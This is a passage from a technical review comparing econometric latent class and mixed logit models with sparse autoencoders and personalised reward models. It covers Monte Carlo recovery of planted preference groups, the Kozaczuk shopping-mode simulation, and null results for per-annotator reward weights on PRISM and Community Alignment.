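A regression over many answers would hide this because it gives only one average slope. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward model's reliance on features such as length as the coefficients in a linear regression of the score on those features. It stresses that the coefficients depend on both the reward model and the sample of answers. The ratio of two coefficients could serve as a trade-off between the features, but it may not apply to answers from another chatbot.

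Engineers can also penalize length themselves. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model to produce answers that a reward model scored highly, but subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. Leaving aside the reward model's own response to length, a feature that adds 2 points then makes up for 50 extra tokens under the smaller penalty and 25 under the larger one.

The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and fewer answers to open-ended factual questions were correct. Neither of these side effects occurred without the penalty. An economist might call this substitution, because confident wording can raise the score without using many tokens. But since the engineers chose the size of the penalty, the experiment does not show how many more words a reader would accept in exchange for better content.

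Style would be a worse unit than length because there is no natural way to count it, although Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour or penalise answers that resemble the writing of particular language models. Specific phrases are easier to handle, but as things to be valued rather than as the unit of value. When Fein and colleagues made correct answers begin with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. In a model that dislikes length, a researcher could measure how many extra words lower an answer's score as much as such an admission does.

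Developers could also have annotators wait longer for some answers than for others, or spend part of a small budget on each answer they choose. The annotators' choices would then show their trade-offs in seconds or money.

### Trade-offs computed from internal features

The trade-offs discussed so far describe models' outputs, except in TasteNet-MNL, which is designed to compute the value of time as an intermediate result. A researcher can measure the output trade-offs by changing the inputs and observing the predictions, so they do not show whether an internal feature labelled "price" makes the predictions respond to price.

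Take a ticket recommender that calculates each ticket's vector from its attributes and scores it by an inner product with the user's vector $u$. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has found a direction $d_f$ labelled "fare" and a direction $d_t$ labelled "journey time". The researcher raises the fare of many tickets by one euro and records the average change $k_f$ in the activation of the fare feature. She does the same for one minute of travel time to get $k_t$. The value of a saved minute according to these features is

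$$\frac{k_t\,(u^{\top}d_t)}{k_f\,(u^{\top}d_f)}$$

The factors $k_f$ and $k_t$ are needed because activations have no units of their own. If $k_f = 0.5$ and $u^{\top}d_f = -0.4$, one euro lowers the score by 0.2 through the fare feature. If $k_t = 0.25$ and $u^{\top}d_t = -0.4$, one minute lowers it by 0.1 through the time feature, so a minute is worth $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$ euros.

She then compares this with the trade-off from the outputs. Suppose one more minute lowers the ticket's full score by 0.1, as expected, but one more euro lowers it by 0.3. The output value of a minute is then only 0.33 euros, and a third of the effect of price does not pass through the fare feature. The feature would therefore explain only part of the price sensitivity, even if the output value matched people's choices exactly.

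Some of what is needed to measure a reward model's trade-offs already exists. Fein and colleagues calculated a concept direction for length from the final-layer vectors of wordy and concise correct answers, and another for expressions of uncertainty. A researcher could work out how much each direction contributes to the score and divide one contribution by the other.

The length direction is the average difference between the two sets of vectors, so its contribution to the score must equal the average difference between the two sets of scores. The internal and output trade-offs must therefore agree on the answers used to compute the directions, whatever the reward model has learned. Comparing them is informative only with new answers, or with directions from another source, such as a sparse autoencoder trained on other texts.

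The exchange rate between the length direction and a second direction is also informative at an earlier layer. To find it, the researcher would add a measured amount of the length direction there, run the later layers, and see how much of the second direction restores the original score. The rate could differ from text to text, so she would have to report its spread as well as its average.

None of the studies described here has computed a trade-off from features extracted in this way and compared it with the trade-off in the same model's outputs. The comparison would be easiest in a recommender trained on choices generated from values of time that the researcher had set, because both trade-offs could be checked against the true value.

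## Recovering preference groups that are known in advance

A researcher who plants preferences in simulated data knows the right answer, which she never does with real choices. She decides how many groups there are, how large they are and what each one wants, and simulates people's choices accordingly. Then she fits the model without using that knowledge, matches the groups it finds to the planted ones and measures the error. Because the error in any one simulated dataset depends partly on chance, she repeats the procedure many times with fresh random draws. Econometricians call this a Monte Carlo study and have long tested their own models this way. Their results are a sensible benchmark for learned models because they show how large the errors can be even when the fitted model has exactly the right form.

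### Fitting a latent class model

Analysts don't know which class each person belongs to, so they can't simply fit a separate logit to each class. They usually use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each person's class membership and estimating each class's preferences.

Suppose a very large number of travellers each choose three times between the fast and the slow train. As before, 60% belong to a class that takes the fast train 27% of the time, and 40% to a class that takes it 62% of the time. The analyst knows none of this and starts by guessing that two equally large classes take the fast train 30% and 50% of the time.

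In the expectation step, she uses Bayes' theorem to calculate each traveller's probability of belonging to each class. Under her guess, someone who took the fast train all three times has an 82% chance of being in the second class, and someone who never took it has a 27% chance. In the maximisation step, she treats these probabilities as fractional memberships. A class's new share is its average membership over all travellers. *A Latent-class Model for Estimating Product-choice Probabilities from Clickstream Data* (2016) derives the same rule for classes of product categories. To re-estimate how a class behaves, she weights each traveller's choices by their membership in that class.

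After one round, the estimates move from 30% and 50% to 29.4% and 52.4%. After many more, they settle at 27% and 62%, with 40% of travellers in the second class. The procedure can be slow, and it took 719 rounds in a simulation of rail passengers in *A Dynamic Choice Model with Heterogeneous Decision Rules* (2020). It never makes the fit worse, but it can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby and not the best overall, so analysts run it from several starting points.

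Three trips per person are just enough here. The analyst must estimate three unknowns (one share and two probabilities), and the proportions of travellers with zero, one, two or three fast trips provide three independent numbers. With one trip each, the data would provide only one number, 41%, and no algorithm could find the classes.

### Counting and matching the classes

The number of classes has to come from somewhere too. Adding a class always improves the fit, so analysts compare models with a criterion that charges for extra parameters. A common one is

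$$BIC = -2\ell + g \ln N$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, $g$ the number of parameters and $N$ the number of people. The model with the lowest value wins. For the travellers, a second class adds two parameters. With 100 people it typically improves the first term by roughly 5 points and costs 9.2, so the analyst would wrongly settle for one class. With 1,000 people it improves the fit by roughly 45 points and costs 13.8. A small sample can therefore hide groups that really exist. The opposite error is also possible, and *A multidimensional latent class Rasch model* (2012) warns that with too many classes the model may no longer be identified.

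Simulation can test the criteria used to choose the number of classes. *Identifying latent classes with ordered categorical indicators* (2020) simulates data with three classes, fits models with one to five, and counts how often each criterion selects three. A thorough test should also include populations without groups, to check whether the method finds groups that don't exist. In *Market segmentation under the choice modelling framework*, Campos Requena (2021) simulated latent classes in two of four experiments and a continuous spread of weights in the other two, in each case with and without a small niche.

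Before measuring any error, the researcher has to match each estimated class to a planted one. The order of the classes is arbitrary, so "class 1" may be the price-sensitive travellers in one run and the price-tolerant ones in the next. Averaging class 1 over many runs could then give a price weight of about −0.125, which is halfway between the two groups' weights of −0.2 and −0.05 and matches neither. The usual remedy is to try the possible pairings and keep the one with the smallest total error.

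Assigning individuals to classes is harder than describing the classes. Even an analyst who knew the true shares and weights of the two classes would put only 77% of travellers in the right class after three trips, because some price-tolerant people happen to take the slow train. Calling everyone price-sensitive would be correct for 60%. In the rail simulation, the fitted model classified 80.53% of cases correctly.

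### Right on average and unreliable in one survey

Martínez-Cruz (2013), in *Implications of Heterogeneity in Discrete Choice Analysis*, tested how well a latent class logit recovers willingness to pay, using a simulated survey about wetland restoration that closely follows a real one. Its 300 respondents, a typical number for such studies, choose among two restoration plans and the status quo. The plans differ in five attributes, including a one-time payment and the number of local farmers retrained in environmentally friendly work.

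Both planted classes put a weight of 0.003 on each retrained farmer, but their price weights are −0.015 (70% of people) and −0.045 (30%). A retrained farmer is therefore worth $0.20 to the first class and about $0.07 to the second, or $0.16 on average. Martínez-Cruz generated 1,000 sets of answers for each length of survey and fitted a model with the correct number of classes to every set:

| Questions per person | Average estimate | 5th to 95th percentile of estimates |
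|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.17 | −$0.19 to $0.56 |
| 6 | $0.16 | −$0.04 to $0.38 |
| 12 | $0.16 | $0.02 to $0.31 |

The averages are almost exactly right, but a researcher in the field has one survey rather than a thousand, and with six questions her estimate could easily be zero or twice the true value. Estimates of the value of keeping one of the plans available were much more precise. That value was about $31, and even with three questions most estimates fell between $25 and $41. A follow-up study, *Latent class logits and discrete choice experiments* (Martínez-Cruz, 2015), also varied the sample size and the differences between the classes. The estimates were again unbiased but widely dispersed in every scenario, including some with more data than most real studies collect.

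These results are for the correct number of classes. In another of the 2013 simulations, 2,000 people belong to six classes, and the last class, with 10% of the population, is barely sensitive to price. Its weights are 8 on quality and −0.10 on price, so its members would pay 80 for one unit of quality. The average across the whole population is about 9.25, and this class contributes 8 of that.

Models with one to five classes all underestimated the average. Only the six-class model's interval contained the true value, and it also contained zero. Many analysts discard solutions in which one class has a price weight close to zero, so they would have rejected this model and chosen five classes, which gave the largest errors. In about 40% of the applications that Martínez-Cruz reviewed, researchers chose the number of classes by their own judgement alone.

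If a learned model's estimate of a planted willingness to pay is off by half in one training run, the model has not necessarily done worse than the econometric benchmark. Comparing them fairly requires fitting both to the same simulated choices.

### Seventy-five planted shopping modes

The largest simulation test of recommender features so far comes from a team at Amazon. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, assume that shoppers' behaviour is a blend of modes, such as "coffee connoisseur" or "new parent". Mode $k$ is a probability distribution $p_k(z)$ over purchases $z$. A user has a few positive weights $w_k$ that add up to one, and each purchase comes from one of her modes, picked in proportion to the weights:

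$$p(z) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(z)$$

Now suppose that the recommender turns each purchase into a vector $f(z)$ and that the user embedding $u$ is the average of these vectors. The expected value of an average equals the expected value of one of its terms, so

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = \sum_z p(z)\, f(z) = \sum_k w_k \sum_z p_k(z)\, f(z) = \sum_k w_k\, d_k$$

In the last step, $d_k$ is the centre of mode $k$, meaning the average vector of purchases made in that mode. If the centre is (1, 0) for dog products and (0.6, 0.8) for baby products, a user who is 70% dog lover and 30% new parent has an expected embedding of (0.88, 0.24).

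This is the form that a sparse autoencoder assumes, with the mode centres as its directions and the weights as its activations. But knowing the form doesn't guarantee recovery. As with the shared factors in a reward model, a matrix $R$ could mix the centres while a matching change to the weights cancels the mixing. Requiring each person to have no negative weights and only a few positive ones excludes most such matrices. The derivation holds only approximately for a transformer, which computes each purchase's vector using the other purchases.

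To test recovery, Kozaczuk and colleagues had one language model write descriptions of 75 modes and gave each of 100,000 imaginary users a weighted mix of two to six of them. A second language model then wrote each user's purchase history to match those weights, except that 5% to 20% of the purchases were unrelated to any of the user's modes. The histories contained 5.8 million purchases in total.

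They made embeddings in two ways. In the first, they averaged text embeddings of the product names, sometimes compressed to between 16 and 128 coordinates. In the second, they trained SASRec, a transformer recommender, to predict the next purchase and averaged its 256-coordinate final-layer vectors. They shuffled each history first, because the simulated users choose every purchase independently of the previous ones. In real shopping histories the order matters, so the transformer's task was simpler than usual.

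The autoencoder had 300 features, four for every planted mode. Training adjusted the sparsity penalty until the average number of active features equalled the true average number of modes per user. A researcher with real data could not do this, because she would not know that average.

### How close the recovered modes are

Kozaczuk and colleagues match each feature to the mode whose weights correlate best with its activations across users. They add up the activations of features that match the same mode. If one feature responds to dog food and another to dog toys, both count towards the "dog lover" mode. This is more lenient than the one-to-one matching used for latent classes and in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of simulated tests for autoencoders.

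They report three measures. The first is the cosine between a user's matched activations and her true weights, averaged over users. The second is the correlation between a typical feature and its best-matching mode. The third is the share of modes for which some feature's direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the mode's centre. For the transformer embeddings, they found:

| Method | Cosine with users' true weights | Median correlation per feature | Modes found |
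|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for linear methods | 0.78 | | |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.58 | 0.28 | 97% |
| Same, with similar features merged | 0.54 | 0.54 | 95% |
| Independent component analysis | 0.53 | 0.62 | 59% |
| Clusters of users (k-means) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 52% |
| Topic model of the raw purchases | 0.37 | 0.27 | |
| Principal component analysis | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0% |

The ceiling comes from a regression that predicts the true weights from the embeddings. Because this regression is fit to the true weights, no linear method without access to them should do better.

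The autoencoder found 73 of the 75 modes, far more than any other method. Principal component analysis found none because its directions must be perpendicular, while the centres of related modes, such as "coffee connoisseur" and "tea lover", point in similar directions. On the averaged text embeddings, the autoencoder found every mode.

The autoencoder was much less successful at measuring how much of each mode a person has. Its average score was about 0.58. A method would get that score if it described the user who is 70% dog lover and 30% new parent as 45% dog lover and 55% gardener, although the actual errors may take other forms. Part of the shortfall comes from the embeddings, since even the regression reaches only 0.78. The autoencoder achieves about three quarters of the regression's score, and this fraction hardly changes when the population has 15 modes instead of 75.

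The count of 73 also leaves out the features that match no mode well. With 300 features, the typical one has a correlation of 0.28 with the mode it matches best. Many of the poor matches are fragments of a mode, and merging features with similar directions raises the typical correlation to 0.54. A researcher with real embeddings could also merge features, but without known modes she could not check whether she had merged too many.

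When the recommender had only 64 coordinates, fewer than the number of modes, the ceiling fell to 0.58 and the autoencoder's score fell to 0.41. The autoencoder still found 71% of the modes, while independent component analysis found none.

### Why independent component analysis sometimes wins

Independent component analysis looks for directions along which users' values are as statistically independent as possible. On the transformer embeddings, its components track individual modes better than the autoencoder's features do (0.62 against 0.54, even after merging). On averaged text embeddings with 48 or more coordinates, it also measures users' weights better than the autoencoder does.

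One reason is that the simulation satisfies the method's main assumption almost perfectly. Apart from the modes' popularity and the rule that the weights add up to one, whether a simulated user is a new parent has no bearing on whether she is also a birdwatcher or a meal prepper. Real tastes are correlated, so the advantage might well shrink outside the simulation. A second reason is that the method had 75 components, exactly one per mode, so it had no spare ones to split a mode across, whereas the autoencoder had 225 components.

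In any simulation test, the ranking of the methods depends partly on which method's assumptions the planted data share. A researcher would need to plant correlated modes as well before recommending one of the methods for real shoppers.

### The comparison with random directions

A large dictionary can also match planted modes by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposed a control, an autoencoder whose directions start random and must stay close to their starting values. If it matches the planted modes as well as a fully trained autoencoder does, then learning the directions contributed little to the match.

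Kozaczuk and colleagues ran this control on the averaged text embeddings. It did about as well as the trained autoencoder only when the embeddings were compressed to very few coordinates. Geometry explains much of this. With 16 coordinates, there is nearly a one in four chance that at least one of 300 random directions has a cosine of 0.7 or more with a given mode. With 128 coordinates, the chance is practically zero. Finding modes in larger embeddings is therefore real evidence of learning. Kozaczuk and colleagues did not include the control in their tests on real data, where the dictionary has four times as many features as the embedding has coordinates.

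The planted problem was also fairly easy. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* planted 3,200 features in 100 coordinates, with about 20 active at a time. Three popular kinds of autoencoder reproduced 67% to 73% of the variance in the vectors but recovered almost none of the planted features, although a fourth kind recovered nearly all of them in one version of the simulation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found full recovery only when extremely few features were active at once. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features are right, and success with 75 modes may not carry over to a recommender that must represent thousands.

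### Real shoppers and film viewers

Real users have no planted modes, so Kozaczuk and colleagues instead tested whether the features help find particular groups. A language model named the features, another model picked those relevant to a request such as "new parents", and the system ranked users by their activations on the chosen features.

They used purchases by 5,027 American shoppers, some of whom had reported life events in a survey, and film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users. The measure is lift, the factor by which members of the wanted group are more common among the top-ranked users than in the whole population:

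| Task | Sparse autoencoder | Independent components | Clusters | Comparing texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future buyers in six product categories | 1.93 | 1.86 | 1.85 | 1.39 |
| New parents and people who had moved | 5.30 | 4.75 | 4.29 | 2.13 |
| Film audiences, SASRec | 2.53 | 1.99 | 2.16 | 1.64 |
| Film audiences, BERT4Rec | 2.38 | 2.08 | 2.41 | 1.64 |

The life-event result is the most impressive because the answers come from the survey, not the purchases. The autoencoder's lead over the other decompositions is less certain. On the film data, its differences from simple clusters are not statistically significant. On the shopper data, its lead over independent components on life events nearly vanished when a different language model named the features.

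Some features also measured how much people watch rather than what they like. Kozaczuk and colleagues compared the users who scored highest on each feature with other users who had watched as many films. They relabelled the feature as a measure of activity if the two groups had the same tastes. The same check would be worthwhile for any feature named after a taste.

These tests show that real embeddings contain named features that are useful for finding people, but they can't show that the features are the true modes, because quite different decompositions find almost the same people.

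### A mode is not a latent class

It would be natural to read "73 of 75 modes" as the recovery of 73 preference groups. But a mode and a latent class describe different things:

| | Mode | Latent class |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Partial, in several modes at once | Complete, in one class that the analyst doesn't know |
| Content | How often each product turns up | Weights on price and other attributes |
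| Options the person turned down | Not in the model | Needed for estimation |
| Effect of a new price | Undefined | Follows from the weights |

Mode weights also give different probabilities from class membership. Suppose people take the fast train 27% of the time in one mode of rail travel and 62% in another. Someone with mode weights of 0.6 and 0.4 draws a mode independently for each trip, so she takes the fast train on two consecutive trips 16.8% of the time, the same as in the earlier model without classes. In the two-class model, the figure is 19.8%.

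The more serious gap concerns what produces the purchases. Suppose that all travellers have the same weights, −0.2 on price and −0.1 on time, but live near two different stations. At the first, where 60% of them live, the fast train costs ten euros more than the slow one. At the second it costs only 2.50 euros more. The purchase records then look exactly like those of the two classes:

| | Two classes, one extra fare | One class, two stations |
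|---|---|---|
| Fast train, first group | 27% | 27% |
| Fast train, second group | 62% | 62% |
| The same after the extra fare becomes 20 euros everywhere: first group | 5% | 5% |
| Second group | 50% | 5% |
| Everyone | 23% | 5% |

A recommender that records only which tickets people bought would produce the same embeddings in both worlds, and an autoencoder could find the same two modes. A language model might well label them "budget traveller" and "premium traveller". Those labels would be wrong in the second world, where everyone cares equally about the fare, and a railway that relied on them would expect almost five times as many fast-train passengers as it would get.

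People in the same mode can also have different preferences. A traveller with weights of −0.1 on price and zero on time takes the fast train 27% of the time too, because the extra ten euros lower its utility by 1 and the saved time adds nothing. She is indistinguishable from a price-sensitive traveller in the purchase records. If the fast train became another ten minutes faster at the same fare, the price-sensitive traveller's probability of taking it would rise to 50%, while hers would stay at 27%.

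The simulation by Kozaczuk and colleagues could not have revealed such differences. Their language model wrote purchase histories from descriptions of modes, without a set of options or prices to choose from, so there were no utility weights to recover. Their result is strong evidence that an autoencoder can find recurring patterns of purchases. To test for latent classes, a researcher would give each group of simulated users its own attribute weights and let them choose from realistic lists at varying prices. The researcher would then train the recommender on the choices, lists and prices, and check whether its features predict how each group responds to a price that was not in the training data.

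### Planted users in reward models

Mixture reward models come closer to the econometric model, because each group in them has its own scores for the options. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, combine several Bradley–Terry models:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sum_k s_k(x)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_k(A)-r_k(B))}}$$

This is a two-option latent class logit whose class shares $s_k$ depend on the prompt $x$. Each scorer $r_k$ is a linear layer on top of a frozen reward model, so it corresponds to one direction in that model's internal space.

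To test the design, they took two datasets in which every response has separate ratings for qualities such as humour, clarity and factual accuracy, 14 in all. They turned each rating into a comparison and removed the name of the quality, so that the training data looked like the votes of people who care about different things. The best scorer for each quality predicted its comparisons correctly 92.1% of the time on average in one dataset and 81.1% in the other, compared with about 66% and 76% for a single reward model.

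Choosing the best scorer separately for every quality is a lenient matching rule, since it uses the test answers and allows the same scorer to be chosen for several qualities. When a second network picked the scorers from a description of what the user wanted, accuracy fell to 82.2% and 78.3%. The planted groups also consist of comparisons rather than people. The model treats every comparison as an independent draw and ignores which ones came from the same person, although that is the main source of information about classes in econometrics. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis proved that binary comparisons alone cannot identify hidden types in their model, so the separation between scorers probably comes partly from the prompts and the restriction to linear layers.

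In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder that takes a handful of comparisons by the same user and outputs a probability distribution over a vector $z$. The reward model then scores each response given $z$. Variational preference learning is therefore posterior prediction with a neural network. Because $z$ is continuous, the model resembles a mixed logit more than a latent class logit.

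They planted two users who rank four kinds of pet. Both have the same favourite and the same least favourite, but they disagree about the two in between. They also built users from a dataset of rated chatbot answers, where each user always prefers the answer with the higher score on one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. With GPT-2, a small language model, the accuracies were:

| Planted users | Single reward model | With user vector |
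|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets, only where the users disagree | 63.3% | 100% |
| Two users of a chatbot | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Four users of a chatbot | 53.5% | 61.5% |

In the first row, a model that does not distinguish between users gets almost 95% of the comparisons right, because the two users agree on most of them. High average accuracy therefore does not show that a model has learned how users differ. With four chatbot users, the personalised model is only eight percentage points more accurate than the single model.

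For the two chatbot users, a plot of $z$ shows two clusters that match the planted types, although the encoder never received the types as labels. Poddar and colleagues did not report how many users the clusters would classify correctly, so the result is hard to compare with the 77% and 80.53% from the travel models. The planted users also answered with perfect consistency, unlike real people. When Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the answers that the encoder reads, the model still predicted better than a single reward model, but when they reversed half, which leaves no information about the user, it did only as well as the single model.

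## Finding differences between real people

Researchers design planted users to differ, but real annotators may differ only slightly, or in ways that a reward model's internal vectors do not capture. A method that fits separate weights for each annotator will produce different weights even if their preferences are the same, because it can fit noise in each person's votes. The weights are evidence that preferences differ only if each annotator's weights predict her choices outside the training data better than shared weights or another annotator's weights do.

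### Personal weights on a shared basis

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts an idea from recommender systems. Users' rewards can be pictured as a table with one row for each user and one column for each possible response. Almost all of the table is empty, and LoRe fills it in by assuming that every row is a mixture of the same few basic rows.

Nobody can list all possible responses, so LoRe uses a reward model that computes several scores for each response instead of one. In the simplest version, the model computes these basis scores by multiplying its final internal vector by a matrix. A user's reward is a weighted average of the basis scores. If a response scores 2 on one and −1 on another, a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives it 1.1. Training fits the basis and all users' weights together. For a new user, LoRe keeps the basis fixed and fits only her weights, which takes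 just a few comparisons.

A weight of 0.7 does not show whether this user is unusual, since everyone else may have 0.7 too. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, therefore splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares, $\bar{w}$, and a personal part, $\delta_u$:

$$r_u = e^{\top}V(\bar{w}+\delta_u)$$

The product $V\bar{w}$ is the population direction, which describes the preferences all users share, and $V\delta_u$ describes how user $u$ departs from it. In a mixed logit, the corresponding quantities are the mean weights and one person's deviation from the mean. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves an ordinary reward model, which gives each response the same score for every user. Comparing the two versions on held-out votes shows how much the personal parts improve the predictions.

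The votes alone cannot determine the split between $\bar{w}$ and the personal part $\delta_u$, because adding the same amount to everyone's $\delta_u$ and subtracting it from $\bar{w}$ changes no prediction. Eldagla and colleagues penalise the size of both parts, and in their main settings they penalise the personal part much more heavily.

Reward Basis Decomposition also allows negative weights. LoRe bans them, so it needs two opposite basis scores to represent two people with opposite tastes. On a simulated population, Reward Basis Decomposition reached 89.0% with one basis score, while LoRe did no better than chance (50.9%) with one and reached 88.8% with two.

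### What the personal part adds

Eldagla and colleagues fitted both methods to vectors from a pretrained reward model with eight billion parameters, which also served as the baseline. They used data from 200 English-speaking annotators in Community Alignment. Each annotator had at least 50 usable comparisons, and the median was 225. They held out 20% of the conversation turns for testing and another 20% for choosing settings. They ran LoRe from its released code after correcting the formatting error that had inflated its accuracy.

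| Community Alignment | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Difference from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward model | | 0.640 | |
| LoRe | 0.995 | 0.61 | −0.032 ± 0.005 |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | 0.725 | 0.67 | +0.030 ± 0.004 |

LoRe had almost memorised its training votes. Its weights would have looked like a detailed description of 200 different people, but they predicted those people's other choices less accurately than a model trained without any data from them.

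Reward Basis Decomposition did better than the base model, but only because of the population direction. The personal parts changed its accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The penalty on the personal parts could have suppressed real differences, so Eldagla and colleagues varied its strength and also removed it. The personal parts still added nothing (−0.0012 ± 0.0024 without the penalty). They also added nothing for the 37 annotators with at least 250 comparisons, so a simple shortage of data is less likely to be the explanation.

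The personal parts did not help with new people. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model on 140 annotators, froze everything shared, and learned only $\delta_u$ for the other 60:

| Comparisons from each new annotator | Population direction only | With personal part | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.666 | 0.654 | −0.012 ± 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.666 | 0.655 | −0.011 ± 0.010 |
| 25 | 0.666 | 0.663 | −0.003 ± 0.004 |
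| 50 | 0.666 | 0.661 | −0.005 ± 0.003 |

The population direction itself worked as well for these newcomers as for the annotators in the training data, beating the base model by 0.029.

In PRISM, the 1,029 annotators have a median of only 15 held-out comparisons each. The population direction raised accuracy from 0.590 to 0.633 on a single split, and using a person's own direction instead of another person's made almost no difference. A similar single fit on Community Alignment gave a gain of 0.069, more than twice the 0.030 in the main experiment, so the error margin understates the uncertainty in the gain from the population direction.

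The "shared" direction fitted on PRISM describes what one group of annotators had in common when judging one collection of responses. It scored 0.598 on Community Alignment, below the base model's 0.636, so it does not describe human preference in general.

Some proposals depend on personal weights capturing real differences between people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses LoRe-style weights to build simulated juries, in which each juror represents one annotator. If each juror's weights have only memorised the annotator's past votes, the jurors will disagree, but not in the way the people they represent would.

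### What the positive controls rule out

A null result can mean that no differences exist or that the method cannot detect them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested the method on two sets of planted preferences.

For the first, they built 60 simulated users, each of whom likes a few of ten concepts and dislikes a few others. All of them judge the same responses, and for 37% of the distinct pairs at least two users disagree. With 14,400 comparisons in total, each user has about 240, roughly as many as a typical annotator from Community Alignment. On one split, the accuracies were:

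| Direction used to predict a user's choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base reward model | 0.480 |
| One direction for everyone | 0.522 |
| Another user's | 0.577 |
| The user's own | 0.911 |
| The planted direction | 1.000 |

Over four runs, a user's own direction beat another user's by 0.40 on average, so the method can clearly detect strong individual differences. Even with differences this strong, it identified people poorly. About half of the fitted directions were closer to another user's planted direction than to the correct user's.

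The second control used real responses from PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues took the differences between chosen and rejected responses, removed the component along one selected direction, and replaced it with a signal of known size. The signal pointed one way for half of the users and the opposite way for the rest. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the signal to 0.83 with it, and the method put 99% of users in the right group.

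This rules out a broken method and shows that 15 comparisons can be enough to reveal a personal preference. But the planted preference was very strong. The smallest nonzero signal reported was half as long as a typical difference between two responses. These vectors have 4,096 coordinates. If the differences were spread evenly over all of them, the typical component along any one direction would be 1/64 of the length, so the signal was about 32 times larger than that. Real differences are not spread evenly, so this comparison is rough. Even so, the experiment does not show how weak a detectable preference can be.

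The users in both controls also never contradict themselves, and their tastes are linear in the model's space. A real annotator might like bluntness in career advice but dislike it in answers about grief. A single personal direction could miss such a preference entirely, and Eldagla and colleagues say that their controls do not rule out weaker or differently encoded preferences.

### PRISM's participants, two years later

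*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 530 of the original PRISM participants again, two years after the first study. The researchers had used the ratings from the first study to train two chatbots, one on everyone's pooled ratings and one that also learned a vector for each person. As in LoRe, each person's vector is a weighted combination of shared components. Without knowing which was which, the participants then talked to these two chatbots, an untuned model, and a model that received a description of the participant in its prompt.

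People preferred both of the tuned chatbots to the other two, but the one with personal vectors did only marginally better than the one trained on pooled ratings. This agrees with the null result on PRISM, even though the test was quite different, with people judging new conversations. But tastes may have changed in two years, and chatbots had certainly changed, so newer ratings might work better than the old ones did.

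Kirk and colleagues give another reason pooled training might do so well. People with different preferences also tend to ask different things, so a model can get from the prompt alone some of the information a personal vector would provide.

The study also used GPT-4o to simulate each participant. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots much as people did overall, but predicted individual judgments far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. Good results with simulated users are therefore weak evidence that a method captures differences between real people.

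*P-GenRM* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its reward model, which writes its own scoring criteria for each user, beat earlier personalised reward models on PRISM and Chatbot Arena by an average of 2.77% at eight billion parameters. It also beat a reward model trained on pooled votes. However, these comparisons are between whole methods, so part of the gain may come from better judgement in general rather than personalisation. Giving the model another user's history, as Asano and colleagues did in psychology experiments, would separate the two effects.

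### Differences in how people use a scale

PRISM's participants do differ from one another in a way that is easy to measure. Besides choosing between responses, they rated them on a scale from 0 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 participants that converts a shared reward model's score into that person's rating:

$$rating = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j$$

The offset $\beta_j$ is high for generous raters, and the slope $\alpha_j$ is high for those who spread their ratings widely. A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so Raj moves each estimate towards the population average and keeps only the fraction

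$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

of a person's apparent departure from it. Here $\tau^2$ is the true variance between people and $V$ is the sampling variance of this person's estimate.

These personal lines reduced the typical error in predicting held-out ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or by 8.58%. The share of pairs that the model ordered correctly stayed at 0.6834, because a rising straight line never changes which of two responses scores higher.

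Most of the improvement comes from the offsets. If one participant rates two responses 40 and 60 and another rates them 70 and 90, the second participant is 30 points more generous, but they agree about which response is better. In a choice model, the offset cancels because it is the same for both responses, and the slope acts like the scale $\sigma$. A personal feature that predicts ratings well may therefore contain no information about taste.

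### Annotators who prefer prose to lists

Movva and colleagues did find personal weights that help predict choices, and they found them in Community Alignment, the dataset where Reward Basis Decomposition found none. Instead of searching a reward model's vectors, they used the named features from their sparse autoencoder. For each feature, they estimated a separate weight for every annotator with many votes, and then the mean and standard deviation ($\tau$) of the true weights over annotators. The five features with the largest spread were:

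| Feature | Mean weight | Spread $\tau$ | Annotators with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafted text without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Concrete suggestions, no ethical or social critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

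The 18% is Movva and colleagues' own estimate. The other percentages in the last column follow from the normal distribution that their model assumes.

Annotators' differences over prose are large enough to matter. When one of two otherwise equally good responses is more prose-like by one standard deviation, an average annotator chooses it 41% of the time, an annotator one $\tau$ above average 51%, and an annotator one $\tau$ below average 31%. The ranking of the features by spread is also fairly stable. When Movva and colleagues estimated it separately in two halves of the annotators, the rank correlation was 0.77.

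To test prediction, they then fitted one set of weights to the less active annotators and used it as the starting point for each of the more active ones. They adjusted only each person's weight on prose, using 1 to 16 of her conversations, and predicted her choices in the rest. With 16 conversations, AUC rose by up to 1.1%, a statistically significant gain.

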